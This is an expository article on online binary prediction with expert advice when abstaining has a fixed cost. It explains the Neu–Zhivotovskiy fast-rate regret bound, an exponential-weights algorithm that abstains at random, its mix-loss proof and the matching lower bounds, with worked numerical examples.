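# Fast rates for online prediction when abstention has a fixed cost

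## Online prediction, regret and the option to abstain

Online prediction is the part of machine learning theory in which an algorithm makes forecasts one at a time and finds out whether each was right before making the next. ("Online" refers to this order of events, not to the internet.) Here, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, which might stand for "dry" and "rain" in tomorrow's weather. Before each forecast, the algorithm, called the learner, can consult N other forecasters, called experts. An expert may be a person, a weather model or a crude rule such as "always answer 0", and the theory does not require experts to be accurate.

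The theory also assumes nothing about the outcomes. They may follow a pattern, be random, or come from an opponent who knows the learner's method and picks them to do the most damage. No learner can guarantee few mistakes under such conditions, so researchers ask only that it do nearly as well as the best expert in hindsight. The learner's regret is its excess loss over that expert. If the learner must answer every question, its regret can grow like the square root of the number of questions, whatever algorithm it uses.

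*Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) shows that a learner with finitely many experts can keep its regret below a fixed bound, however long the sequence runs, if it may abstain at slightly less than half the loss of a mistake. The loss for abstaining can be as high as 0.49 of a mistake, only just below the average of 0.50 from guessing by coin flip.

### The protocol

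A game lasts T rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. Each of the N experts announces 0 or 1, and the learner sees all the announcements.
2. The learner answers 0, 1 or *, where * stands for abstention. It may use random numbers to choose.
3. The environment, which is the name for whatever produces the outcomes, reveals the correct label, 0 or 1.
4. The learner pays 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for an abstention.

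The loss of 0 or 1 for an answer is called the 0-1 loss, and c is called the abstention price. In the basic version, c is a fixed number that the learner knows. The environment may know the learner's full strategy, but not the random numbers used to choose the current answer.

The learner sees the label in step 3 even when it abstains, so it can still check which experts were right and adjust how much it relies on each one. Only the learner can abstain; the experts must predict 0 or 1 in every round.

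An expert's total loss is simply its number of mistakes. The comparator is the expert with the smallest total, which nobody can identify before the last round. Regret is then

regret = max over experts i of E[learner's total loss − total loss of expert i],

where the expectation E averages over the learner's random choices. Suppose that in 100 rounds the best expert makes 20 mistakes, while the learner makes 15 mistakes and abstains 16 times at a price of 0.49. The learner has paid 15 + 7.84 = 22.84, so on this run it finished 2.84 behind. Regret can also be negative, since the learner has an action that the comparator lacks. And because it measures only a difference, a small regret is compatible with a dreadful record: if the best of the experts errs on 300,000 questions out of a million, a learner with a regret of 69 has a total loss of 300,069.

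Giving abstention a fixed cost puts mistakes and abstentions on one scale. This is a modelling choice; *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), for instance, counts them separately.

The learner needs random numbers whether or not it can abstain. Suppose there are two experts, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1, and the learner uses no randomness. An environment that knows the learner's method can work out each answer in advance and reveal the opposite label. When the learner abstains, the environment reveals 0. If the learner abstains k times, its loss is ck from the abstentions plus T − k from the answers, which are all wrong. The expert that always answers 0 errs on at most T − k rounds. Exactly one of the two experts errs in each round, so the better one also errs at most T/2 times. Subtracting the smaller of these two bounds from the learner's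 loss leaves a regret of at least cT/2, whatever k is. With c = 0.49 and a million rounds, this is 245,000. Neu and Zhivotovskiy adapted this example from Thomas Cover, who studied the prediction of binary sequences in the 1960s.

### Why regret grows when the learner must answer

The same two experts also show where the square root comes from. Suppose a fair coin produces the labels, and the learner may now randomise but not abstain. Each answer is wrong with probability 1/2, so the learner's expected number of mistakes is T/2, as is that of an expert picked in advance. But the comparator is whichever expert did better in hindsight, and its expected number of mistakes is below T/2 because heads and tails seldom come out exactly even.

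If the coin produces more 1s than 0s, the expert that always answers 1 makes fewer than T/2 mistakes, and the shortfall is half the difference between the two counts. That difference behaves like the position of a random walk that moves one step right for each 1 and one step left for each 0. After T steps the walk is on average about √(2T/π) steps from its start. Half of that is √(T/(2π)), so the better expert makes about T/2 − √(T/(2π)) mistakes on average. Over a million rounds, the learner averages 500,000 mistakes and the better expert about 499,601, a gap of 399. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, give this derivation and prove that the coin is the worst environment for a learner with two experts.

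The average regret of 399 over sequences of coin flips also implies a lower bound against an adversary. An average cannot exceed all the values that go into it, so for every learner there is at least one sequence of a million labels on which its regret is 399 or more. An environment that knows the learner's strategy can find that sequence and use it.

Gravin and colleagues also identify the rounds in which the gap grows. While one expert is ahead, that expert and the learner each make half a mistake on average on the next flip, so the expected gap between them doesn't change. When the two experts are tied, one of them will be right on the next flip, so the smaller of the two mistake counts doesn't rise. The learner still makes half a mistake on average, so the expected gap grows by half a mistake at every tie. A random walk of a million steps is at zero about 798 times, which again gives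 an expected gap of about 399 mistakes.

With two experts, a good learner's regret need not be much larger than this figure. Cover found an algorithm whose regret never exceeds √(T/(2π)) + 1/2 (Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella, 2022, *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*). For N experts, a standard method called multiplicative weights guarantees regret of at most √(T log N / 2), with the natural logarithm, and no algorithm can improve on that expression asymptotically when both T and N grow. The literature calls regret of order √T the slow rate. Regret per round still tends to zero, and a regret of 399 mistakes in a million rounds is only 0.04 percent. But total regret keeps growing, by a factor of ten when the number of rounds grows by a factor of a hundred.

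### Chow's rule and the price of one half

Charging for abstention began in pattern recognition, where the probabilities are usually part of the model. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) traces the optimal rule to a 1957 paper by C. Chow. Chow's better-known sequel, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), related the best system's error rate to its rejection rate. The cost model is now named after Chow.

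Suppose the true probabilities of the two labels are known, and let p be the probability of the likelier one. Answering with that label has an expected loss of 1 − p, and abstaining has a fixed loss of c, so the forecaster should abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, that is, when p is less than 1 − c. If c is 0.4 and rain has probability 0.7, the forecaster should predict rain, with an expected loss of 0.3. If rain has probability 0.55, predicting it has an expected loss of 0.45, so the forecaster should abstain. If c is 0.49, the forecaster should abstain only when the probability of rain is between 0.49 and 0.51. When the two losses are equal, either choice is optimal, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, where they give a general version of the rule for any number of labels and any loss.

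Wegkamp and Yuan (2011), in *Support vector machines with a reject option*, interpret the cost of abstaining as the largest probability of error one will tolerate. Someone who finds it hard to set a cost may find this probability easier to specify. Franc and colleagues also considered two formulations without a cost, in which the learner either answers as often as possible while keeping the error rate on answered questions under a limit, or minimises that error rate while answering a required share of the questions. When the probabilities are known, the solution to both is to abstain when the risk of error exceeds a threshold, with some randomisation at the threshold itself.

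With two labels, the option to abstain is useless if abstaining incurs a loss c of 1/2 or more. The likelier label has probability at least 1/2, so predicting it has an expected loss of at most 1/2, which abstaining can at best match. (With three equally likely labels, a guess is wrong two times in three, so abstaining would still help at a loss somewhat above 1/2.) The argument also holds when the probabilities are unknown. In the adversarial game, the learner can replace every abstention with a private fair coin flip. The environment cannot see the flip, so the expected loss is exactly 1/2 whichever label it reveals. Abstaining at c = 1/2 therefore does not help the learner, and regret of order √T is unavoidable, as in the fair-coin example.

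The important quantity is therefore 1/2 − c, the difference between the expected loss of a coin flip and the cost of abstaining. When c = 0.49, this difference is 0.01. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), who had found a parallel effect for independent random data, suggest in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* that abstaining at such a cost can be seen as passing a hard question to someone whose answers are only slightly better than random guesses. A person who is right 51 percent of the time makes an average of 0.49 mistakes per question.

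Chow's rule cannot be applied directly to the online game because an adversary can choose the labels, so there may be no probabilities to know. The learner can use only the experts' current announcements and their record so far.

### The bound of Neu and Zhivotovskiy

For a price c below 1/2, Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that a randomised learner can achieve

regret ≤ the smaller of log N / (2(1 − 2c)) and √(T log N / 2).

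The logarithm is again the natural one. The square-root expression is the familiar guarantee for a learner that must answer. The other expression is the fast rate, which does not depend on T. Since 1 − 2c is twice the discount, this bound equals log N divided by four times the discount. Halving the discount therefore doubles the bound, as does squaring the number of experts. The paper's abstract and introduction give the simpler bound log N / (1 − 2c), which is twice as large. The learner is a variant of exponential weights, an old algorithm that lowers an expert's weight after each mistake. When c is at least 1/4, no other learner can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

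With 16 experts log N is about 2.77, and the guarantees come out as follows.

| Rounds T | Learner must answer | Abstention at c = 0.49 | Abstention at c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 117.7 | 69.3 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,177 | 69.3 | 6.9 |
| 100,000,000 | 11,774 | 69.3 | 6.9 |

With 16 experts and a million rounds, lowering the abstention cost c from 0.5 to 0.49 reduces the guaranteed regret from 1,177 to 69.3. In a short game, the same reduction does not improve the guarantee. The fast-rate bound becomes the smaller of the two regret bounds once T exceeds log N / (2(1 − 2c)²), which for 16 experts is about 3,470 rounds at c = 0.49 and 35 at c = 0.4.

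To have the fast guarantee from round 3,470 on, the learner must set its learning rate, which governs how sharply it marks down an expert after a mistake, to 2(1 − 2c). Neu and Zhivotovskiy's formula for this rate switches to that value only for games of about 13,860 rounds or more. For lengths in between, using 2(1 − 2c) instead of the formula's value gives the smaller bound.

The fair coin illustrates how such a small discount can matter. With two experts and c = 0.49, the bound is 17.3, compared with a gap of 399 for a learner that must answer. On coin flips, the average loss is 0.50 for an answer and 0.49 for an abstention, so each abstention saves a hundredth of a mistake. Abstaining only at the 798 or so ties would save about 8 mistakes, far too few to close the gap. But the two experts' records also stay close for long stretches around the ties, and about 40,000 abstentions, 4 percent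 of the rounds, would be enough.

Regret bounds that do not grow with √T were known before 2020, but for arbitrary sequences they relied on a curved loss, such as the squared error of a forecast between 0 and 1. With 0-1 loss, they usually required random data and a margin assumption, roughly that the label probabilities are seldom near 1/2. *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) treats both kinds of condition in one framework.

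The learner can abstain and the experts cannot. Neu and Zhivotovskiy think this asymmetry is probably part of the explanation for the new result, but not a sufficient one. An abstention adds 0.49 to the learner's loss, nearly as much as a random guess adds on average, so a learner that abstains too often does badly. If one expert is right in all of a million rounds, a learner that always abstains has a regret of 490,000. The bound of 69.3 holds both for that sequence and for the coin flips, so the learner has to abstain often when the experts' records don't clearly favor one answer, and rarely once one expert has a much better record than the others.

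## The algorithm and why its regret stays bounded

The learner needs a running measure of how divided the experts are so that it can abstain often while their records are close and seldom once one of them is well ahead. Neu and Zhivotovskiy derive this measure from exponential weights. In every round, the learner adds up the weight behind each answer and is more likely to abstain when the weight is more evenly divided.

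### The algorithm

Before the first round, the learner fixes a learning rate η > 0 and gives every expert a weight of 1. Each round has five steps, which Neu and Zhivotovskiy call Algorithm 1.

1. Observe what the experts announce.
2. Compute p, the share of the total weight that belongs to experts announcing 1.
3. Let p* be the larger of p and 1 − p. The answer with this share behind it is the majority answer. (If p is exactly 1/2, take 1.)
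4. Abstain with probability 2(1 − p*). Otherwise, give the majority answer.
5. Observe the label and multiply the weight of every expert who was wrong by exp(−η).

The learner never abstains when the experts are unanimous (p* = 1) and always abstains when the weight is evenly split (p* = 1/2). In between, the probability of abstaining falls linearly as p* rises. It is 0.8 when 60 percent of the weight is on one side and 0.2 when 90 percent is.

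A comparison with plain exponential weights, which is designed for a learner that must answer, helps explain the formula 2(1 − p*). Plain exponential weights draws one expert at random in proportion to weight and repeats that expert's answer, so it gives the majority answer with probability p* and the minority answer with probability 1 − p*. A learner could get the same probabilities by choosing its answer with a fair coin flip on a 2(1 − p*) fraction of occasions, selected at random, and giving the majority answer on the rest. Half of the coin flips produce the minority answer, which therefore has probability 1 − p*.

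Algorithm 1 follows this procedure but abstains whenever the procedure would flip a coin. Each abstention reduces the expected loss by 1/2 − c, whichever label the environment reveals.

The price c appears in none of the five steps. It enters only through the learning rate, which the learner sets to 1 − 2c. That is 0.2 when c = 0.4 and 0.02 when c = 0.49, so at the higher price a mistake takes only about 2 percent off an expert's weight. (A rate of 2(1 − 2c), which Neu and Zhivotovskiy also use, is slightly too large. The reason comes out of the proof.)

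In Chow's rule, by contrast, the forecaster abstains when the probability is between c and 1 − c, so the cost directly sets the range. Outside that range, the distance from it doesn't matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that at c = 0.2 the forecaster gives the same answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. In Algorithm 1, shares of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to abstention probabilities of 0.24 and 0.08, whatever the value of c. The rules differ because p in Algorithm 1 is a share of weight and need not be close to any probability of the label. An adversarial environment can make the side with more weight wrong arbitrarily often.

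### One round by hand

In an example with c = 0.4 and η = 0.2, three equally weighted experts predict 1, 1 and 0. The experts predicting 1 hold two thirds of the weight, so p* = 2/3. The learner abstains with probability 2/3, answers 1 with probability 1/3, and never answers 0.

If the label is 0, the learner's expected loss is 2/3 × 0.4 for the abstention plus 1/3 × 1 for the wrong answer, or 0.600. If the label is 1, only the abstention adds loss, and the expected loss is 0.267. Plain exponential weights would have expected losses of 0.667 and 0.333. Abstention lowers the expected loss by 0.067 in both cases, which is the discount of 0.1 multiplied by the probability of abstaining.

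The learner then multiplies the weight of each expert that was wrong by exp(−0.2) = 0.819. If the label was 0, the weights become 0.819, 0.819 and 1, and the third expert's share rises from 33.3 to 37.9 percent. If the experts make the same announcements again, the learner abstains with probability 0.758, because the vote is now closer. If the label was 1, the weights become 1, 1 and 0.819, the third expert's share drops to 29.0 percent, and the probability of abstaining on the same announcements drops to 0.581.

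### The mix loss keeps up with the best expert

The proof compares the learner's loss with an auxiliary quantity called the mix loss. In a round where expert i has share qᵢ of the weight and loss ℓᵢ (0 or 1), it is

mix loss = −(1/η) log( q₁ exp(−η ℓ₁) + … + q_N exp(−η ℓ_N) ).

No one incurs the mix loss, but it is useful because the sum inside its logarithm is exactly the factor by which the total weight shrinks in that round. In the worked round with label 0, the total weight falls from 3 to 2.637, a factor of 0.879, and −log(0.879)/0.2 gives a mix loss of 0.644. With label 1, the mix loss is 0.312.

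Suppose the mix losses of all T rounds add up to M. The total weight starts at N, and each round multiplies it by exp(−η × mix loss), so after the last round it is N exp(−ηM). The best expert has made L* mistakes and has a remaining weight of exp(−ηL*). One expert's weight cannot exceed the total, so

exp(−ηL*) ≤ N exp(−ηM).

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

M ≤ L* + (log N)/η.

This inequality is much older than the work on abstention. It holds for every learning rate and every sequence of labels, and it does not depend on c or the learner's answers. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) lists it in an analysis of exponential weights, along with the lower bound that M is never below L*. The total mix loss therefore stays within (log N)/η of the best expert's total, however long the game lasts.

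If a learner's expected loss never exceeded the mix loss in any round, this guarantee would apply to it, and its regret would be at most (log N)/η. Plain exponential weights does not meet this condition. In the worked round, its losses were 0.667 and 0.333, while the corresponding mix losses were 0.644 and 0.312. Algorithm 1's losses were 0.600 and 0.267, both below the mix loss. We still need to show that Algorithm 1's expected loss stays at or below the mix loss in every round.

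### The learner's loss stays below the mix loss

Both quantities depend only on r, the share of the weight on experts who turn out to be wrong. In the worked round r is 2/3 if the label is 0 and 1/3 if it is 1. A wrong expert contributes exp(−η) times its share to the sum in the mix loss and a correct one contributes its whole share, so

mix loss = −(1/η) log( 1 − r(1 − exp(−η)) ).

Plain exponential weights has an expected loss of r, the probability of drawing an expert who is wrong. Algorithm 1 replaces coin flips that occur with probability 2(1 − p*) and saves 1/2 − c on each, a total saving of (1 − 2c)(1 − p*). The wrong experts are either the majority or the minority, so the minority's share 1 − p* is the smaller of r and 1 − r. Hence

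expected loss of Algorithm 1 = r − (1 − 2c) min(r, 1 − r).

This loss is piecewise linear in r. It rises from 0 at r = 0 to c at r = 1/2 with slope 2c, then to 1 at r = 1 with the steeper slope 2(1 − c).

The mix loss is also 0 at r = 0 and 1 at r = 1. It is convex in between, because minus the logarithm of a linear function is convex, so its graph lies above each of its tangents. It is therefore enough to compare the tangents at the two ends with the two straight pieces.

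The tangent to the mix loss at r = 0 has slope (1 − exp(−η))/η, which is at least 1 − η. With η = 1 − 2c, this lower bound equals 2c, the slope of the first piece. The tangent and the first piece both start from 0, so the tangent is never below the first piece. The mix loss is never below the tangent, so it is never below the first piece either.

At r = 1 the tangent has slope (exp(η) − 1)/η, which is at most 1 + η for learning rates up to 1. With η = 1 − 2c, this bound equals 2(1 − c), the slope of the second piece. Both lines equal 1 at r = 1 and the tangent is no steeper, so for r < 1 the tangent is never below the second piece. The mix loss is above this tangent too.

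The first comparison covers r ≤ 1/2 and the second covers r > 1/2, so Algorithm 1's expected loss never exceeds the mix loss. The values for c = 0.4 and η = 0.2 are as follows.

| Weight on wrong experts, r | Plain exponential weights | Mix loss | Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.312 | 0.267 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.400 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.644 | 0.600 |
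| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.880 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the rounds gives an expected total loss of at most M, which is at most L* + (log N)/η. With η = 1 − 2c,

regret ≤ log N / (1 − 2c).

The regret bound does not depend on the number of rounds. The proof assumes nothing about the labels, and the weights depend only on the announcements and labels, not on the learner's random draws. The bound therefore holds even if the environment knows all the weights in advance.

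For some sequences, the learner's regret comes close to this bound. Suppose that one of 16 experts is always right and the other 15 are always wrong, again with c = 0.4 and η = 0.2. The 15 heavily outvote the good expert in the first round, and the learner's expected loss is 0.925. The good expert has more than half of the weight after 14 rounds, and after 40 rounds the expected loss per round is down to 0.004. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the expected losses add up to about 13.0, compared with a bound of 13.9. Nearly all of this loss occurs while the learner is finding out which expert to trust.

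### How large the learning rate may be

The bound is (log N)/η, so a larger learning rate η would make it smaller. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's rate of 2(1 − 2c) would halve it, to log N / (2(1 − 2c)). The figures of 69.3 and 6.9 given earlier for 16 experts were calculated with that rate, but the algorithm does not achieve those figures when it uses that rate.

With the doubled rate, the comparison at r = 0 still works, because (1 − exp(−η))/η is at least 1 − η/2, which equals 2c. The comparison at r = 1 fails because the tangent is too steep. Its slope, (exp(η) − 1)/η, is always greater than 1 + η/2, which equals 2(1 − c). The learner's expected loss is therefore slightly above the mix loss when nearly all the weight is on wrong experts. At c = 0.4, for example, the slopes are 1.230 and 1.2, and the expected loss is above the mix loss by 0.0003 at r = 0.99.

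An environment can make this small difference accumulate. Suppose 16 experts take turns being right, so that in each round one announces the correct answer and the other 15 announce the wrong one. After 16 rounds, every expert has made 15 mistakes and the weights are equal again. With c = 0.4 and η = 0.4, the learner's expected loss over these 16 rounds is 15.0116, so its regret grows by 0.0116 per cycle and reaches about 723 after a million rounds. With η = 0.2, the regret on the same sequence falls by about 0.09 per cycle.

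The largest learning rate for which both comparisons hold solves (exp(η) − 1)/η = 2(1 − c), which gives 0.354 at c = 0.4 and 0.0395 at c = 0.49. For 16 experts, the corrected regret bounds are 7.8 and 70.2, only slightly above the faulty figures. The simpler rate 1 − 2c gives 13.9 and 138.6. All of these bounds are constant in T and grow in the same way as c approaches 1/2, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid that growth.

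### What the discount pays for

Without abstention, the learner has to compromise on its learning rate. Its expected loss in a round is r, which exceeds the mix loss by an amount that de Rooij and colleagues call the mixability gap. A standard inequality of Hoeffding's limits the gap to η/8 per round. Over T rounds this gives

regret ≤ (log N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term comes from having to identify a good expert, and it shrinks as the learning rate η grows. The second comes from the gaps, and it grows with η. Their sum is smallest at η = √(8 log N / T), where the two terms are equal and add up to √(T log N / 2). For 16 experts and a million rounds, the best η is about 0.0047 and each term is about 589. Exponential weights gets a slow rate in this analysis because a longer game requires a lower learning rate.

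For small η, the gap between the loss of plain exponential weights and the mix loss is close to (η/2) r(1 − r), so it vanishes when the experts agree and is largest when the weight is evenly split. The saving from abstention, (1 − 2c) min(r, 1 − r), follows the same pattern. With η = 1 − 2c, the saving is about four times the gap when r is 1/2 and about twice the gap when r is close to 0 or 1. Algorithm 1 therefore saves most in the rounds where the gap is largest. The second term of the bound disappears, so there is no longer a reason to lower the learning rate in longer games.

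The factor of two near the ends also explains why the learning rate can almost, but not fully, double. Doubling it would use up the whole margin there, leaving no room for the small terms that the approximation omits.

A second proof works with the variance of the experts' losses, without using the mix loss to bound the learner's loss in each round. It is due to van der Hoeven (2020), in *Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification*, and uses the same abstention probability. The weights come from AdaHedge, a version of exponential weights that de Rooij and colleagues designed to adjust its own learning rate as the gaps accumulate. Let V be the sum of r(1 − r) over all rounds, which is the total variance of the experts' losses under the current weights. Before any saving from abstention, AdaHedge's regret is at most

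2√(V log N) + (4/3) log N + 2.

For any positive number η, the first term is at most (log N)/η + ηV. The total saving from abstention is at least (1 − 2c)V, because min(r, 1 − r) is never smaller than r(1 − r). Choosing η = 1 − 2c makes the saving cancel ηV, which leaves

regret ≤ log N / (1 − 2c) + (4/3) log N + 2.

Here η appears only in the proof. The learner doesn't have to set it, and so doesn't need to know the abstention cost c or the length of the game. This makes the regret bound slightly larger. For 16 experts at c = 0.49, it is 144.3 instead of 138.6.

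### Abstention in place of a curved loss

The older way to remove the gap was to change the learner's loss function. Suppose the learner may announce any number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. An expert who announces 0 or 1 still loses 0 or 1, but a learner who announces the weighted vote p loses r², or r − r(1 − r). Here too the learner loses less than r, and the reduction is largest when the experts are split. The reduction comes from the curvature of the squared loss, which makes the loss from a forecast in the middle smaller than the expected loss from choosing randomly between 0 and 1.

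The general property is called mixability. A loss is mixable if there is a learning rate at which, for any expert predictions and weights, the learner can make a forecast whose loss is at most the mix loss whatever the outcome. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) derives the fast rate for squared loss from this property. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2022) notes that strongly convex losses, which have at least a fixed amount of curvature everywhere, are a special case. According to van Erven and colleagues, mixability characterises constant regret in prediction with expert advice.

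The 0-1 loss is not mixable when the learner must answer. If the experts' weight is evenly divided (r = 1/2), such a learner has an expected loss of at least 1/2 on one of the two labels, while the mix loss is below 1/2 for every positive learning rate. By abstaining, the learner loses c on either label. If c is below 1/2, a small enough learning rate makes the mix loss exceed c.

An abstention is thus equivalent to a forecast of 1/2. Under squared loss, such a forecast incurs a loss of 1/4 whichever label follows, the same as an abstention at c = 1/4. Algorithm 1 uses this correspondence. If each abstention counts as 1/2, the average of its output is p. Neu and Zhivotovskiy write that the linear loss has in effect become mixable for the procedure that computes p. They believe they are the first to use the mix-loss technique without assuming anything directly about the loss.

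The rule that turns p into an answer or an abstention doesn't depend on how the learner computed p. Neu and Zhivotovskiy therefore think it plausible that a more refined way of combining the experts, such as Vladimir Vovk's Aggregating Forecaster, would improve the bound.

### Why the abstentions must be random

The proof bounds the learner's expected loss over random draws that the environment cannot predict. If the environment could predict them, the earlier example of one expert who always announces 0 and another who always announces 1 would apply, and the regret would be at least cT/2. A learner that cannot abstain needs randomness for every class of at least two prediction rules, a result that *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* credits to Cover.

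A natural way to try to protect a deterministic learner in practice is to keep the weights of Algorithm 1, treat p as a probability, and apply Chow's rule to it. With c = 0.4, this learner abstains when the majority's share is below 0.6 and gives the majority answer when it is above 0.6.

Suppose the algorithm runs with η = 0.2 against two constant experts, one that always announces 0 and one that always announces 1. They start with equal weight, so the learner abstains in the first round, and the environment reveals 0. The expert that announces 0 now has 55.0 percent of the weight. The learner abstains twice more, the environment reveals 0 both times, and that expert's share rises to 59.9 percent and then to 64.6 percent. In the fourth round, the learner answers 0 for the first time, and the environment reveals 1. The share falls back to 59.9 percent, so the learner abstains in the fifth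 round, and the environment reveals 0.

From then on, the game repeats every two rounds. The learner incurs a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for an abstention, a total of 1.4, while the expert who always announces 0 makes one mistake. The regret therefore grows by 0.4 every two rounds, which is exactly cT/2 over T rounds, or 200,000 in a million rounds. The weights never settle on one expert because the environment reverses the trend each time the learner predicts instead of abstaining.

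On the same sequence of labels, Algorithm 1 does better than the best expert. When the share is 64.6 percent and the label is 1, it abstains with probability 0.709 and has an expected loss of 0.575. When the share is 59.9 percent and the label is 0, it abstains with probability 0.803 and has an expected loss of 0.321. Its expected loss is therefore 0.896 every two rounds, while the best expert makes one mistake, so the regret falls by about 0.104 every two rounds. The environment can calculate both probabilities in advance, but it has to choose the label without knowing whether the learner will answer.

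## How the bound depends on the price

The guarantee for Algorithm 1 grows without limit as the abstention price c approaches 1/2. Neu and Zhivotovskiy show in their Theorem 9 that no other algorithm can avoid this growth. The theorem covers prices between 1/4 and 1/2 and games of at least 4 log N rounds. For a suitable set of N experts, every learner has an environment against which its regret is at least

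a constant × the smaller of log N / (1 − 2c) and √(T log N).

The constant is the same for all N, T and c in this range.

### Why a smaller discount means more regret

A simple example shows where the factor 1/(1 − 2c) comes from. Take c = 0.49 and two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. Before the game, the environment secretly picks one of the two labels by a fair coin flip. In each round, it reveals that label with probability 0.52 and the other with probability 0.48.

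The expert who always predicts the favoured label has an expected loss of 0.48 per round. Abstaining gives a loss of 0.49, which is 0.01 higher than that expert's, and predicting the other label gives an expected loss of 0.52, which is 0.04 higher. To match the better expert, the learner has to find out which label is favoured, which it can do only by counting. After n rounds the favoured label is ahead by 0.04n on average, but the lead fluctuates by about √n. These are equal at n = 625, so the learner needs several hundred rounds to tell which label is favoured.

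Suppose the learner knows everything about how the environment works except which label it favours. Its best strategy is to answer with the leading label when the lead is at least 14 and to abstain otherwise, because at that lead the odds that the leading label is the favoured one are better than 3 to 1. Over an unlimited number of rounds, this learner on average abstains 544 times and gives the less likely answer 106 times. Its expected loss therefore exceeds that of the better expert by 544 × 0.01 + 106 × 0.04, or about 9.7. No learner can do better on average over the two possible favoured labels, so every learner has a regret of about 9.7 or more for at least one of them. With the largest learning rate that its proof allows, Algorithm 1 guarantees a regret of at most 17.6 for two experts at this price.

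For other prices c, the environment can reveal the favoured label with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2c). The loss from abstaining is then (1 − 2c)/2 more than the better expert's expected loss, and finding the favoured label takes on the order of 1/(1 − 2c)² rounds. Halving 1 − 2c halves the extra loss per abstention but quadruples the number of rounds needed, so the regret doubles. The construction requires c ≥ 1/4, because the probability would otherwise exceed 1.

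The logarithm of N appears when the questions come in several kinds. With four kinds, there are 16 ways to assign a constant answer to each kind, and each of 16 experts can follow a different one. The environment picks a favoured label for each kind separately. Labels for one kind give no information about the others, so the learner must solve the two-expert problem four times, and its regret is four times as large. In general, m kinds of question require N = 2^m experts, so the regret grows with log N.

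| Price c | Probability of the favoured label | Regret forced on any learner, 16 experts | Guarantee of Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.45 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 14.8 |
| 0.49 | 0.52 | 38.7 | 70.2 |
| 0.499 | 0.502 | 387 | 694 |

The figures are for long games. The forced regret does not shrink as the game continues, because neither an answer nor an abstention has a lower expected loss than the best expert. At all four prices, the guarantee is only about twice the forced regret, so Algorithm 1 has little room for improvement in the worst case.

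### Abstention as a forecast under a curved loss

Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove Theorem 9 by a different route, which makes the connection between abstention and curved losses exact. They code the labels 0 and 1 as −1/2 and +1/2, code an abstention as a forecast of 0, and measure the loss of a forecast g on a label Y by |Y − g|^q. A correct answer then has a loss of 0, and a wrong answer is at distance 1 from the label and has a loss of 1. An abstention is at distance 1/2 from either label and has a loss of (1/2)^q. This equals c when

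q = log₂(1/c).

The game with abstention is therefore a forecasting game with loss |Y − g|^q in which the learner may use only three forecasts. At c = 1/4, the power q is 2 and the loss is the squared error. The power falls to 1.32 at c = 0.4 and 1.029 at c = 0.49. At c = 1/2 it is 1, and the loss is the absolute error, which has no curvature. For c from 1/4 to 1/2, the discount is between 0.25(q − 1) and 0.35(q − 1), so a small discount corresponds to a slightly curved loss.

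Audibert (2009) had already proved lower bounds for these losses in *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation*. In that setting, a method receives n examples drawn independently from one distribution and chooses a prediction rule that has to do nearly as well on a new example as the best of N given rules. For q between 1 and 2, but not too close to 1, every method has an expected excess loss at least of order log N / ((q − 1)n) on some distribution, which may depend on the method.

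A standard conversion links the two settings. Suppose an online learner has regret R over T rounds of independent examples. If we stop it after a random number of rounds between 0 and T − 1 and use its current rule to predict a new example, the expected loss equals the learner's average expected loss per round, so it exceeds the best expert's by R/T. Audibert's lower bound applies to this excess, so R must be at least of order log N / (q − 1), which is the same order as log N / (1 − 2c).

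One step of this proof does not work as written. Audibert uses two kinds of distribution. In the first, each question has a fixed label, and the only difficulty is that some kinds of question may not have appeared yet. This gives a lower bound of order log N / n, without the factor 1/(q − 1). That factor comes from the second kind, in which the labels are nearly fair coin flips. The rule with the smallest expected loss then forecasts a number strictly between −1/2 and +1/2, but an expert who must answer 0 or 1 cannot make such a forecast. Neu and Zhivotovskiy cite the fixed labels to argue that the best rule always answers −1/2 or +1/2, but they take the factor 1/(q − 1) from the bound for nearly fair labels.

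The theorem's conclusion still holds, because the environment with favoured labels uses only experts who answer 0 or 1 and forces regret of the same order, with better constants. Even if it held as stated, Audibert's bound would imply a regret of only 0.77 for 16 experts at c = 0.49, compared with 38.7 in the table.

### From the fast rate to the slow rate

The lower bound contains the smaller of two expressions because a short game may end before the learner can identify the favoured labels. In a game of T rounds with m kinds of question, each kind comes up about T/m times, so the learner cannot reliably detect a bias of order √(m/T). If this bias is at least twice 1 − 2c, the loss from each abstention exceeds the best expert's expected loss by at least a quarter of the bias. The total excess over T rounds is then of order √(mT), the slow rate.

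Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove this part of the theorem more simply. Raising the price can only increase a learner's total loss and does not change the experts' losses, so a lower bound on regret at one price also holds at every higher price. They start with the bound at the price c where log N / (1 − 2c) and √(T log N) are of the same order, and extend it to all higher prices up to 1/2.

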